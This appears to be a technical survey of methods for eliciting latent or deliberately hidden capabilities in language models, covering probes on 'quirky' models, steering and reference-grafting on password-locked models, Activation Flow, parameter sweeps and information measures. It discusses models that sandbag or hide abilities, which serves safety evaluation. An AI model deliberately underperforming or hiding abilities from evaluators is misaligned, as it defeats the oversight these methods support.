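Probes are most useful to a safety evaluator if they keep working when a model's answers can't be trusted. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The resulting 96 models answered correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and made systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, with Bob in the prompt, they accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

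The researchers trained probes only on Alice's questions, where the correct answer is also the one the model is about to give. A probe could therefore learn to read either one, but on Bob's questions the two can differ. The best method showed the model each question once with each possible answer and trained a probe on both sets of activations. At width 4,096, this takes 8,193 numbers. On Bob's questions, the probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the untruthful and truthful settings.

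A harder test used only Alice's easiest questions for training and Bob's hardest for testing. The probe's AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that followed Bob's errors and 0.87 for one trained on the correct answers, so it recovered 75% of the gap between them. This share varied between datasets, from 92% for judging the sentiment of reviews to 40% for science questions. For a dataset on book authors it was −276%, because the fine-tuning had barely taught Bob's errors and there was almost no gap to recover.

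Probes on middle layers tended to track the truth, while those on later layers sometimes predicted Bob's answer instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where the probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as at its best layer. An evaluator who picked the layer with the highest accuracy on trusted questions could get a probe that repeats the model's errors.

These are good examples of latent knowledge, because the same activations that led to a wrong answer also contained the right one in an easily readable form. But a probe only gives a judgement on a question that someone has already written. It might detect that a program has a security flaw, but it can't write the program. To bring out an ability like writing programs, the evaluator has to change what the model does.

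### Steering and reference-grafting

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs, with every weight left as it was. The simplest version adds a fixed direction $v$ at some layer:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers often find $v$ by recording activations under two conditions, such as honest and dishonest answers, and subtracting one average from the other. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) starts from probes instead. Its edit, called KAPPA, moves a model's prediction towards the answer that a probe reads from the activations, and it improves accuracy.

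Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, applied a different edit to password-locked models, on which Hofstätter and colleagues had found in 2025 that steering failed. They recorded activations with and without the password on about 40 questions and took the difference between the averages as the direction $v$, scaled to length 1. They then ran the model without the password and replaced its activations with

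$$h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t\,v,$$

where $t$ is the average value of $h \cdot v$ with the password. The edit removes however much of $v$ is present and inserts the amount typical of the unlocked model. A search chose five layers at which to apply it. The inserted amount is the same for every question, so the edit can't supply individual answers.

On multiple-choice science questions, the results across eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters were:

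| Method | Gap recovered |
|---|---:|
| Reference-grafting | 94–101% |
| Fine-tuning | 90–103% |
| Setting the amount of $v$ to zero | 6–101% |
| Grafting along a random direction | 0–1% |

The lock behaves like a switch with a threshold, so the exact size of the edit matters. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, $h \cdot v$ was about −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the edit raised the value to roughly 31, about 61% of the way from locked to unlocked. Setting the value to zero covers only 29% of that distance, and it recovered 34% of the accuracy gap on average. A steering vector that is slightly too weak would also make steering look ineffective.

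The direction transfers well between subjects, and one fitted on school science also brought out hidden answers to questions about hazardous biology. But it doesn't transfer between ways of hiding the ability. A direction from a model prompted to fail recovered about 0% of the hidden ability in a password-locked model.

Reference-grafting also fails against circuit-breaking, a defence that trains a model to scramble its activations in certain situations. When Le and colleagues scored only the answer letter, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap on one such model. But the model's text was often incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers. Evaluators who care about more than the answer letter should therefore score full written answers.

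### Activation Flow

Reference-grafting needs an example of the model behaving honestly, which a real evaluator may not have. In *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) replaced that example with a small set of questions and their correct answers.

For each labelled question, the method reads the scores that the locked model gives to the four answer letters. It then sets a target in which the correct letter's score is 5 higher than that of the best wrong letter. The aim is to find a single vector $x$ that moves the scores on all the questions towards their targets when added to the activations at one layer. For a small change in $x$, the scores change by approximately

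$$\Delta(\text{scores}) \approx J\,\Delta x,$$

where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each activation affects each score. The method solves for a small step, recalculates $J$ and continues, for 40 steps in all. The shifted activations then take the place of the honest ones in the grafting formula.

Forty questions give 160 scores, while $x$ has 3,584 entries in Qwen2.5-7B, so many vectors would reach the targets. The version that matches them exactly averaged 92% on the labelled questions but only 61% on the new questions in the test. Restricting each step to the five directions with the most influence on the scores gave 84% on the labelled questions and 85% on the test. The remaining directions were probably specific to the labelled questions.

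Tan and colleagues tested three models, each locked once by a prompt and once by fine-tuning. With 40 labelled questions from ARC-Easy, a school science test, the average accuracies were:

| Condition | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Locked | 0.05 | – |
| Activation Flow | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Honest | 0.92 | 0.79 |

No method trained on OpenBookQA, a second science test. On ARC-Easy, Activation Flow recovered 92% of the gap and fine-tuning recovered 95%. That difference could easily be noise, since there were only 100 test questions. On one Mistral model, however, fine-tuning was clearly better, at 0.88 against 0.69 for Activation Flow.

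The locked score of 0.05 shows how artificial these locks are. Guessing among four letters would score 0.25, so a model that scores 0.05 must be identifying the correct answer and avoiding it. A model that imitated a weaker one, getting some questions right and others wrong, might be harder to unlock with so few labels.

### What a parameter count means for an edit

Equal parameter counts don't mean that a capability was equally close to appearing in the model's behavior, because methods with similar counts can act on the model differently. In Llama-3-8B, a one-vector soft prompt and a graft at one layer each have 4,096 parameters, and a yes-or-no probe has 4,097. The probe changes nothing in the model, the soft prompt acts only through the input, and the graft overrides part of the model's computation at every position.

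Reference-grafting at five layers of the same model uses 20,480 numbers, which are averages rather than trained values. Le and colleagues found that two to five pairs of examples were enough to calculate them. The directions come from the unlocked model, so treating them as fixed and counting only one target value per layer, five in total, would repeat the mistake of choosing directions from a known solution. Anyone who can calculate the directions also has the password, which unlocks the model with no trained numbers.

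The count for Activation Flow is more informative because the method never uses the unlocked model. Tan and colleagues compare its 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B with the 10,092,544 in their rank-16 LoRA, which is about 2,800 times as many. However, they didn't look for the smallest LoRA update that works, and the TinyLoRA experiments suggest that far fewer parameters might have been enough.

Both methods also learned from the same 40 answers. Each answer was one of four letters, or at most 2 bits, so together they contained at most 80 bits. That is too little information to teach a model school science, and this limit is better evidence of elicitation than the size of either update.

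Some edits require no trained parameters. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared models under honest prompts and under prompts that told them to fail. They looked for attention heads whose activity became less connected to that of related heads, and switched those heads off. In all four models, this recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off random heads did on average, and it lowered accuracy under honest prompts by at most 1.25 points.

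A count of zero would be misleading here, because choosing the heads also takes information. Picking 50 heads out of 1,024 can take up to 284 bits, more than the 208 bits in TinyLoRA's 13 parameters. Niyigaba and colleagues chose their heads with a fixed rule, but the rule needed activations from the honest model. For any edit, an evaluator should therefore report the number of parameters and any labelled examples and honest-model activations used to make the edit.

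A small edit can unlock an ability without showing how the model hides it. Activation Flow found directions nearly perpendicular to those from honest activations, even in models that either kind of direction could unlock. In two other locked models, Activation Flow scored 0.72 and 0.82, while the honest direction scored no more than 0.03, so a failed edit may only mean that the direction was wrong.

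## Running the sweep and fitting a curve

A single successful update gives only an upper bound, and perhaps a very loose one. To find where an ability starts to appear, an evaluator repeats the same training at many parameter budgets and plots the gap recovered against the budget. The sweep has six steps:

1. Choose one method that can train anything from very few parameters to very many, such as TinyLoRA, and keep to it.
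2. Space the budgets evenly on a logarithmic scale, for example 1, 3, 10, 30 and so on up to 100,000.
3. Search for the best learning rate again at each budget.
4. Repeat the best setting with several random seeds, which change the random directions and the order of the examples.
5. Stop each run when its score on a separate set of validation questions stops improving.
6. Score the chosen runs on test questions that played no part in these choices.

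With the 11 budgets in this example, trying seven learning rates with five seeds each would take 385 runs. Trying each learning rate with one seed, then repeating only the best one at each budget with four more seeds, takes 121.

Even logarithmic spacing can be too coarse. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) fine-tuned a very small BERT model to judge the sentiment of film reviews and found that performance jumped between neighbouring budgets. An evaluator who sees such a jump should test more budgets between those two. The experiment kept the model's embeddings fixed, so the random directions covered only 413,314 of its 4.4 million parameters. Any budget reported as a percentage of parameters should use the smaller number as its denominator.

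The learning rate needs a fresh search at each budget because the same rate moves the model further when more parameters are trained. Adam, the usual training algorithm, changes each trained number by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. If $u$ numbers control $u$ perpendicular directions of equal length, the weights move a distance of about $\eta\sqrt{u}$, so 256 parameters move the model 16 times as far per step as one parameter does. Kulkarni and colleagues allowed for this by dividing their learning rate by $\sqrt{u}$, without searching further. By that rule, the best rate falls by a factor of 100 between 1 parameter and 10,000. Seven rates, each double the last, span only a factor of 64, so no single grid of that size would suit both ends of the sweep.

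Several seeds are necessary because an average can describe a result that no run produced. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes and found that scores on some tasks fell into two clusters, one for runs that had learned the skill and one for runs that had not. A gradual rise in the share of successful seeds can look like a sudden jump in ability as models grow. They didn't study small updates to a frozen model, but scores could easily split the same way there. If half the seeds recover the whole gap and half recover nothing, the average is 50%. One real success is enough to set an upper bound on the number of parameters needed, so an evaluator should report the best seed as well as the average.

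The best of many runs also tends to look better than it is. Kulkarni and colleagues' Bayesian optimisation chose from about 500 measurements per search, each with a standard error of about 3 points. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four trained parameters, the estimated gain on the training problems was 2.3 points, but the model's score on MATH-500 fell by 1.0 point. For the base model, which had a large gain to find, the estimate was 9.2 points and the gain on MATH-500 was 10.3. Selection is most misleading when the true gain is smaller than the noise, as it often is at the smallest budgets.

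The amount of training data should stay the same throughout the sweep. According to *Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper on how much information models absorb in training, the trade-off between data and parameters predicts when LoRA will fall short of full fine-tuning. A parameter count from 500 examples therefore shouldn't be compared directly with one from 50,000.

### The logistic curve

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* applied this kind of sweep to language models to find upper bounds on the number of parameters needed to reach a given score. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between the pretrained model and full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The low counts are informative because the parameters were chosen at random. The pattern held across task formats, subjects, model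 sizes and model families, including reasoning models, and it persisted when the models had more computing time to answer.

The paper also found that a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S, fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the gap recovered. With the number of parameters $n$ on a logarithmic scale, a simple version is

$$g(n) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\log_{10} n - m)}}.$$

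The curve reaches one half at $n_{50} = 10^m$ parameters, where $m$ is the midpoint. The slope $k$ controls how quickly the curve rises. The odds $g/(1-g)$ are the recovered part of the gap divided by the unrecovered part, and each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies them by $e^k$.

Suppose that 100 parameters recover 50% of the gap and 10,000 recover 95%, roughly in line with the paper's figures. The odds go from 1 to 19 in two tenfold steps, so

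$$k = \frac{\ln 19}{2} \approx 1.47.$$

This curve gives 5% for one parameter, 19% for ten and 81% for a thousand. Reaching 99% would take about 130,000 parameters. These numbers are only illustrative, since "up to 50%" describes the best cases and the 95% figure may come from different cases.

In the paper's simplified explanation, each trained parameter helps to encode how to reach knowledge the model already has. This would explain why training a few parameters has a large effect, but a good logistic fit is weak evidence for the explanation, because many processes with a slow start and diminishing returns produce an S-shaped curve.

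### Fitting a small example

Kulkarni and colleagues published enough results for Qwen2.5-7B, the base model, to fit the curve by hand. They trained TinyLoRA updates by RL on hard maths problems at seven budgets. The untrained model scored 43.5% on MATH-500 with sampled answers. They didn't fully fine-tune the model, so the ceiling has to be the score of their largest LoRA update, which was 28.5 points above the untrained model's.

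Rearranging the formula turns the curve into a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{g}{1-g} = k(\log_{10} n - m).$$

Ordinary linear regression on the seven points then gives $k \approx 1.06$ and $m \approx 1.76$, with these results:

| Trained parameters | Gain from RL (points) | Gap recovered | Fitted curve |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.8 | 17% | 13% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 8% | 18% |
| 4 | 6.9 | 24% | 23% |
| 8 | 10.1 | 35% | 29% |
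| 16 | 14.3 | 50% | 36% |
| 64 | 14.4 | 51% | 51% |
| 256 | 16.9 | 59% | 66% |

The fitted curve has its midpoint at 58 parameters and reaches 95% at about 36,000. Both figures fall within the ranges reported in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, which is encouraging because the two studies chose their parameters differently.

The 95% figure is much less reliable than the midpoint. It is 140 times the largest TinyLoRA budget, and a small change in the fitting method changes it a lot. Regression on the log-odds gives heavy weight to points near 0% and 100%, and it fails if a model gets worse or exceeds the ceiling. Fitting the percentages directly by least squares avoids both problems. On the same seven points, this gives a midpoint of 55 but puts the 95% figure at about 75,000.

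The measurements set the upper bound, even when the fitted midpoint is higher. The model recovered half the gap with 16 parameters, so the upper bound is 16. The fitted midpoint is higher partly because the gains level off after 16 parameters in a way that a logistic curve ending at 100% can't fit.

The estimated midpoint also depends on the ceiling. An evaluator who stopped at 256 parameters and took that score as the ceiling would find half the gap recovered at about 6 parameters, a tenth of the fitted midpoint. Scores that level off at the end of a sweep may have reached the true ceiling or may rise again with larger updates, and the only way to tell is to train those updates.

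### The same updates with a different optimiser

If a sweep measured only how accessible the ability already was in the model, the choice of search algorithm shouldn't affect the result. Kulkarni and colleagues' comparison of RL with Bayesian optimisation tests this, because both methods searched the same directions and used about the same number of sampled answers. The study covered ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families and 2,098 training runs.

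The RL method, GRPO, samples four answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. It repeats this for about 400 small steps. Bayesian optimisation instead scores each candidate set of values on one answer to each of 256 training problems. It picks the next candidate from a region around the best one so far. This region grows after a run of successes and shrinks after a run of failures.

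Kulkarni and colleagues limited Bayesian optimisation to values that RL could have reached in its 400 steps. Bayesian optimisation needed about 30% as much training computation as RL.

With four parameters on Qwen2.5-7B, Bayesian optimisation gained 10.3 points, closing 36% of the gap. RL closed 24% with four parameters and needed eight to do about as well. With 8, 16, 64 and 256 parameters, Bayesian optimisation gained 9.1, 13.7, 12.9 and 15.8 points, slightly less than RL each time, probably because some 500 measurements cover four dimensions well but provide only about two per dimension with 256 parameters.

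Since every count is an upper bound, the fairest curve uses the better optimiser's score at each budget. Refitting the log-odds line to those seven scores lowers the midpoint only from 58 parameters to 48, but the flatter slope raises the 95% point from 36,000 to about 670,000. A better search at small budgets should not make an ability look harder to unlock at large ones, and it does so here only because the line is extrapolated. Kulkarni and colleagues also trained LoRA-XS at ranks 1 to 32, which for this model means about 200 to 200,000 parameters. Measurements in that range are far more useful than extrapolating a curve into it, although switching from TinyLoRA to LoRA-XS changes which directions are trained as well as how many.

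### Other models and other parameters

On the base versions of Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, RL with up to four parameters changed accuracy by at most 1.9 points. Bayesian optimisation did about equally well, so poor optimisation is a less likely explanation for the small effect. These results are consistent with the finding that the logistic pattern holds across model families. On the illustrative curve above, with a midpoint of 100, four parameters recover 11% of the gap, which would be 1.7 points if the gap were 15.

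One of the paper's own measurements suggests that these models do not have less latent ability in maths. Llama scored 14.5% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K when it sampled at the standard temperature, which sets how random the choice of tokens is, and 43.9% when it always took its most probable token. Changing how tokens were chosen therefore raised the score by 29 points without any training, while training four TinyLoRA parameters produced almost none of that gain.

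A single parameter that multiplies a model's final token scores by a large number has the same effect as lowering the temperature, so the model almost always picks its most probable token. TinyLoRA can't make this change directly because it adapts only the attention and feed-forward matrices. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, taking the most probable token raises the untrained model's score from 43.5% to 64.0%. That closes 72% of the gap in the worked example with one parameter, compared with 59% for 256 TinyLoRA parameters.

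Much of the gain from the small updates may therefore have come from making the model sample less erratically. When the model always chose the most probable token (greedy decoding), both before and after training, RL's gain on MATH-500 never exceeded 4.0 points at any TinyLoRA budget. With four parameters, RL gained 0.8 points, while Bayesian optimisation, which can train directly on greedy decoding, gained 2.4. An evaluator who had searched over sampling settings for the baseline would have started from 64.0% and drawn a very different curve.

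Prior training also matters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already scores 72.1% on MATH-500 with sampled answers, and even the large LoRA added only 2.9 points, too little to divide into shares. On GSM8K, the same model scored 90.9% without further training, about what Morris and colleagues reported after training 13 parameters, and training 16 parameters added only 0.1 points. These GSM8K results strengthen the doubts about Morris and colleagues' 76% baseline.

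Which model is easier to unlock can depend on the set-up. Morris and colleagues' updates of about 200 parameters recovered far more of the gap for the ordinary 7B model than for the maths-specialised one. Kulkarni and colleagues, testing only on MATH-500, used 256 parameters and recovered 59% of the gap for the ordinary model and 71% for the specialised one. The two studies used different benchmarks, ways of sharing parameters and ceilings, and any of these differences could have reversed the order.

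A parameter count therefore depends on the model, the task, the parameterisation and the optimiser. For example, *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* found that an image classifier of almost constant size needed more trained dimensions to learn 100 categories than to learn ten. Donoway and colleagues similarly define their information measure relative to the whole training algorithm, including the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and every other setting. A count of 16 parameters means little without these details. A usable result would be that 16 TinyLoRA parameters, trained by GRPO on about 100,000 sampled answers, closed half the gap between Qwen2.5-7B and a large LoRA on MATH-500 at the standard temperature.

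### Warning signs

A curve that falls as the budget grows is a sign of noise or failed training. If each larger budget keeps the directions of the smaller ones and adds new ones, setting the extra parameters to zero reproduces the smaller update, so the best possible score can't go down. The worked example has a drop between one and two parameters. Bayesian optimisation beat RL in the same two-parameter spaces by 4.8 points on average, with a standard error of 1.4, so the spaces didn't cause the drop. Starting one of the larger runs from the best smaller solution can fix this and takes little extra compute.

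When results vary widely between seeds, the average describes few of the runs. Kulkarni and colleagues compared the two optimisers on the maths-specialised 7B model, with four parameters and answers chosen by the most probable token. Bayesian optimisation scored 9.7 points higher on GSM8K on average, but the standard error was 11.3 points over three pairs of runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 20 points between pairs. An evaluator who sees a spread like this should plot every run and add seeds before fitting a curve. Kulkarni and colleagues used eight seeds for most experiments with up to four parameters but only three above that, so the worked example has fewer runs at higher parameter counts.

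If the best learning rate tried is the highest or lowest in the grid, the true best is probably outside it and the score is too low. This error is unlikely to affect all budgets equally. If a grid chosen for 10,000 parameters is reused for ten, the best rate for the smaller update will probably be at the top edge, and the fitted midpoint will then be too high. The grid should extend until the score falls on both sides of the best rate.

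How far the trained numbers move can help explain a flat result. If the training signal keeps pushing a number in the same direction, Adam moves it by about $\eta S$ over $S$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the signal is pure noise, the steps largely cancel and the number drifts by about $\eta\sqrt{S}$, which for 400 steps is 5% as far. A failed RL run whose numbers stayed close to zero had no consistent signal. A run whose numbers were still moving steadily when it ended may only have needed more steps or a higher learning rate.

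A large gain from a tiny update is a reason to read the model's answers to see what changed. With two parameters, Bayesian optimisation raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's GSM8K score by 27.3 points when the model always took its most probable token, while RL raised it by 3.0. Part of the larger gain came because the model now finished many answers that it had previously spoiled by repeating itself endlessly.

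## Converting parameters into bits

A sweep finds how many trained numbers are enough, but a single number can carry any amount of information if it has enough digits. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gave a formula that fits any finite dataset to any accuracy by adjusting one parameter, $\alpha$. With the data scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the value at point $x = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ is

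$$f_\alpha(x) = \sin^2\!\left(2^{x\tau} \arcsin\sqrt{\alpha}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is a fixed whole number that sets the accuracy. Doubling an angle moves its binary digits one place to the left, and the squared sine ignores whole half-turns. Each step in $x$ therefore discards $\tau$ digits and reads the next ones, much like moving along a tape. With $\tau = 8$, a thousand data points take about 8,000 binary digits, or 2,400 decimal ones. Boué's own values of $\alpha$ can run to tens of thousands of digits.

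When a single parameter's digits hold all the information in an update, counting parameters doesn't measure how much information that is. A fairer measure is the number of bits, or yes-or-no choices, needed to specify the update.

### Precision and bytes

The 13-parameter update from Morris and colleagues takes up 208 bits, or 26 bytes, in the 16-bit format bf16. When they compared formats on the 3B model, 32-bit updates scored better than 16-bit updates of the same size in bytes, despite having half as many parameters.

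They call this surprising but don't explain it. One possible cause is rounding during training. Between 0.0625 and 0.125, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.0005 apart. Adam's steps are roughly the size of the learning rate, which was at most 0.0002 in their search. If training kept the numbers in bf16, a number that reached 0.1 could get stuck there because every further step would round back to the same value, which wouldn't happen with 32-bit numbers.

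If this is right, the extra digits help training find a good value, but the finished update may work without them. Zhu and colleagues trained TinyLoRA updates to Qwen3.5-4B, each with 3,984 numbers, and rounded every number to one of five values only after training. This takes at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits per number instead of 16, and they report only a minor loss of reward. An evaluator who wants the smallest sufficient number of bits should probably also train at high precision, then round more and more coarsely until the score drops.

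Storing rounded numbers can take more bits than the numbers themselves, because they need a scale that converts them back to their original size. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, trained small updates to models that judge whether another model's output is safe. In one set-up for Llama-Guard-3-8B, each of the 32 layers had a single trained number, rounded to 2 bits, for a total of 64 bits. A separate 16-bit scale for each layer added another 512 bits. Sharing one scale across all the layers cut the total from 576 bits to 80.

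The number of bits used to store a parameter sets only an upper limit on how much it can usefully hold. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models store at most about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter has 8 bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured the limit for small updates by training them on larger and larger datasets until they could memorise no more. LoRA stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter in a model with 2.2 million parameters, and rank-1 updates to Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5.

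This kind of memorisation doesn't depend on what the frozen model knows, so an update's capacity to memorise isn't evidence of latent ability. LoRA on a model with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per trained parameter. When training could also adjust one parameter that scales the model's output scores, this rose to 3.23 bits, more than LoRA stored on a pretrained model.

At 2.0 to 3.4 bits each, 13 numbers would hold 26 to 44 bits. That estimate is shaky because the rates come from much larger updates, so 208 bits remains the safe upper limit.

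### Bits from selection

An evaluator can also add information to a model without training, for example by choosing which attention heads to switch off. Suppose a program generates $N$ random changes to the model's weights, and the evaluator tests them all and keeps the best. Anyone with the same program and random seed can recreate the list, so the evaluator only has to tell them which change to use. That takes at most $\log_2 N$ bits, which is 10 bits for about a thousand changes and 20 bits for about a million.

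Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, turned this into an alternative to ordinary training. Their method tests $N$ random weight changes, keeps the $K$ that score best, and takes a majority vote among the resulting models on each question. On large current models it was competitive with standard methods, including GRPO. A parameter count can't describe this sensibly, because a random change can alter billions of weights although nobody trained any of them. In bits, choosing $K$ changes from $N$ takes at most

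$$\log_2 \binom{N}{K},$$

or about 78 bits for ten changes from a thousand. That is well under half the size of the 13-parameter update.

Gan and Isola also found that helpful changes are extremely rare around small models but common around large, well-pretrained ones. If a fraction $p$ of random changes works, it takes about $1/p$ attempts to find one and about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to identify it. If one change in a thousand brings out an ability, that ability is about 10 bits away, and if only one in a trillion does, it is about 40 bits away. The number of bits directly measures how close a model is to showing an ability, but each extra bit doubles the number of candidates to test, so random search soon becomes impractical.

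The voting complicates the comparison with other methods, since a majority vote often raises accuracy by itself. A fair baseline would take a majority vote over the same number of answers from the untrained model.

An ordinary parameter sweep also involves selection. If an evaluator tries five seeds for TinyLoRA's random matrices and reports the best, the choice of seed adds $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits. Lamb and colleagues count any configuration choice needed to rebuild the model. By that rule, the learning rate adds no bits, because the model can be rebuilt from the final numbers without it.

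A model can also receive information while it is answering. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model improved its answers by asking a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions about each problem. This recovered 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on eight benchmarks in maths, science and code. Because each problem needs ten new bits, the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K would need 13,190 bits, whereas the same 208-bit update works for all of them. The stronger model may also be supplying an ability that the small one lacks.

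### Excess description length

The size of an update doesn't show how much the model had to learn from its training examples. Donoway and colleagues measure this with excess description length (EDL). Just before SFT trains on an example, the model gives some probability $p$ to the example's answer. The loss in bits is $-\log_2 p$, so an answer with a probability of 50% costs 1 bit and one with a probability of 25% costs 2. For $n$ examples,

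$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n L_{\text{test}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before training on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose the losses on four examples are 2.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits, and the final test loss is 0.2 bits. The four losses add up to 3.0 bits. The finished model's expected loss on four new examples is $4 \times 0.2 = 0.8$ bits in total. The EDL is therefore $3.0 - 0.8 = 2.2$ bits, of which 1.8 come from the first example.

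The losses add up to the length of a prequential code, the kind that Voita and Titov used for probes. A sender transmits the answers to a receiver one at a time. Both train identical copies of the model on each answer, then use the updated copies to encode and decode the next, so the receiver ends up with the finished model. The formula subtracts the bits that describe details even the finished model can't predict, such as an arbitrary choice of wording.

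Training may go through the examples several times. The sum includes only the losses from the first pass, but later passes can lower the final test loss and so raise the EDL.

If the labels are random, the model can't learn anything from them that helps with new examples. With four equally likely labels, each new label takes about 2 bits to encode both during and after training, so the EDL is close to zero, even if the model memorises every label it has seen. Donoway and colleagues prove that the EDL is never negative on average, provided that no training step is expected to make the model worse on new examples. Overfitting breaks this condition. If 100 labels take 2 bits each to encode during training but new ones take 2.5 bits at the end, the EDL is −50 bits.

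A single example can sometimes identify the rule. Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to 1,024 possible rules, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. If the correct answer is "yes", the loss is 10 bits and only that rule remains. But the learner gives this a probability of only 1 in 1,024, and a "no" eliminates just one rule. On average, a yes-or-no answer can't provide more than 1 bit of information about the rule, so Donoway and colleagues make a mathematical error when they claim that the average can be larger.

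For elicitation, the more important point is that the list of possible rules may be short. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" can all be correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?". One example is enough to show which kind the task requires. If the three were equally likely, the example would supply about 1.6 bits, and the model could use the arithmetic it already has on every later question.

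EDL can be misleadingly low when an ability helps on only a few test questions. If a newly learned rule lowers the loss by 1 bit on 1% of the questions, the average loss falls by only 0.01 bits. An evaluator interested in a narrow ability should therefore measure EDL on questions that require it.

Like a parameter count, EDL depends on the training algorithm. Suppose a lower learning rate changes the losses in the toy case to 2.0, 1.6, 1.0 and 0.5 bits, and further passes bring the test loss down to the same 0.2. The EDL rises from 2.2 bits to 4.3, although the model, the data and the final performance are the same. Large batches also raise EDL, because the model predicts every answer in a batch before learning from any of them. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as informative, since some algorithms learn more efficiently than others. It also means that EDL can only be compared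 between models trained in the same way.

EDL also does not measure how much information the trained parameters hold, although Donoway and colleagues often describe it that way. It is better described as a measure of the avoidable prediction error the model accumulated while learning. Suppose an update consists of one 16-bit number, and the learning rate is so low that the loss stays near 2 bits for all 100 examples in the first pass. If many more passes bring the test loss down to 1 bit, the EDL is about 100 bits, about six times what the number can store.

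Donoway and colleagues have defined EDL only for supervised training. Extending it to RL is still an open problem, so the 13-parameter RL result has a size in bits but no EDL.

### Signatures of elicitation and teaching

EDL is mainly useful for comparing training sets of different sizes. When training elicits an ability, the first few examples produce most of the improvement, and EDL per example falls from the start. In the toy case, if the loss on each new example equals the test loss at that point, stopping after one, two, three or four examples would give 1.5, 0.95, 0.73 and 0.55 bits per example.

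Teaching can produce the opposite pattern at first. Donoway and colleagues model a task made up of $K$ separate concepts, each of which the learner masters after seeing one example of it. If mastering a concept saves $\Delta$ bits whenever it comes up, then the expected EDL after $n$ random examples is approximately

$$K\Delta\left[1 - \left(1 + \frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right].$$

With 100 concepts and a saving of 1 bit, this gives:

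| Training examples | EDL (bits) | EDL per example |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 26 | 0.26 |
| 179 | 53 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 96 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 |

The first few examples help little because most test questions involve concepts the learner hasn't seen. EDL per example peaks at about $1.79K$ examples. Donoway and colleagues describe this as the point of nearly full coverage, but by their formula the learner has seen only about 83% of the concepts. With $K = 100$ concepts, seeing all of them takes about 519 examples on average.

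The table also shows how an evaluator could mistake teaching for elicitation. If the smallest training set in this case had 500 examples, EDL per example would only fall. The comparison should therefore start with a handful of examples. Even then, EDL per example might peak too early to notice if the task requires only two or three new facts. Learning the answer format can also distort the early part of the curve.

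*Bits That Count* tested these predictions on real models and found that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. Often, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large share of its maximum score. In a preview of the experiments, Donoway and colleagues report that EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching. This pattern held for Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model trained on simple children's stories. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, EDL fell to nearly zero.

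In the most convincing experiment, researchers first taught a model a skill the task required, such as multiplication written with the usual operator. A task that had shown the teaching pattern then showed the elicitation pattern, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the main difference was prior knowledge, this result leaves fewer other explanations open than comparisons between different models or tasks do.

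The experiments also measured when small updates start to fall well behind full fine-tuning. In teaching, this happened once EDL passed a threshold of about 1 bit or more per trained parameter. In elicitation, the threshold was only about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter. At an EDL of 1,000 bits, a small update would need about 10,000 to 100,000 trained parameters to avoid falling well behind in elicitation, but no more than about 1,000 in teaching.

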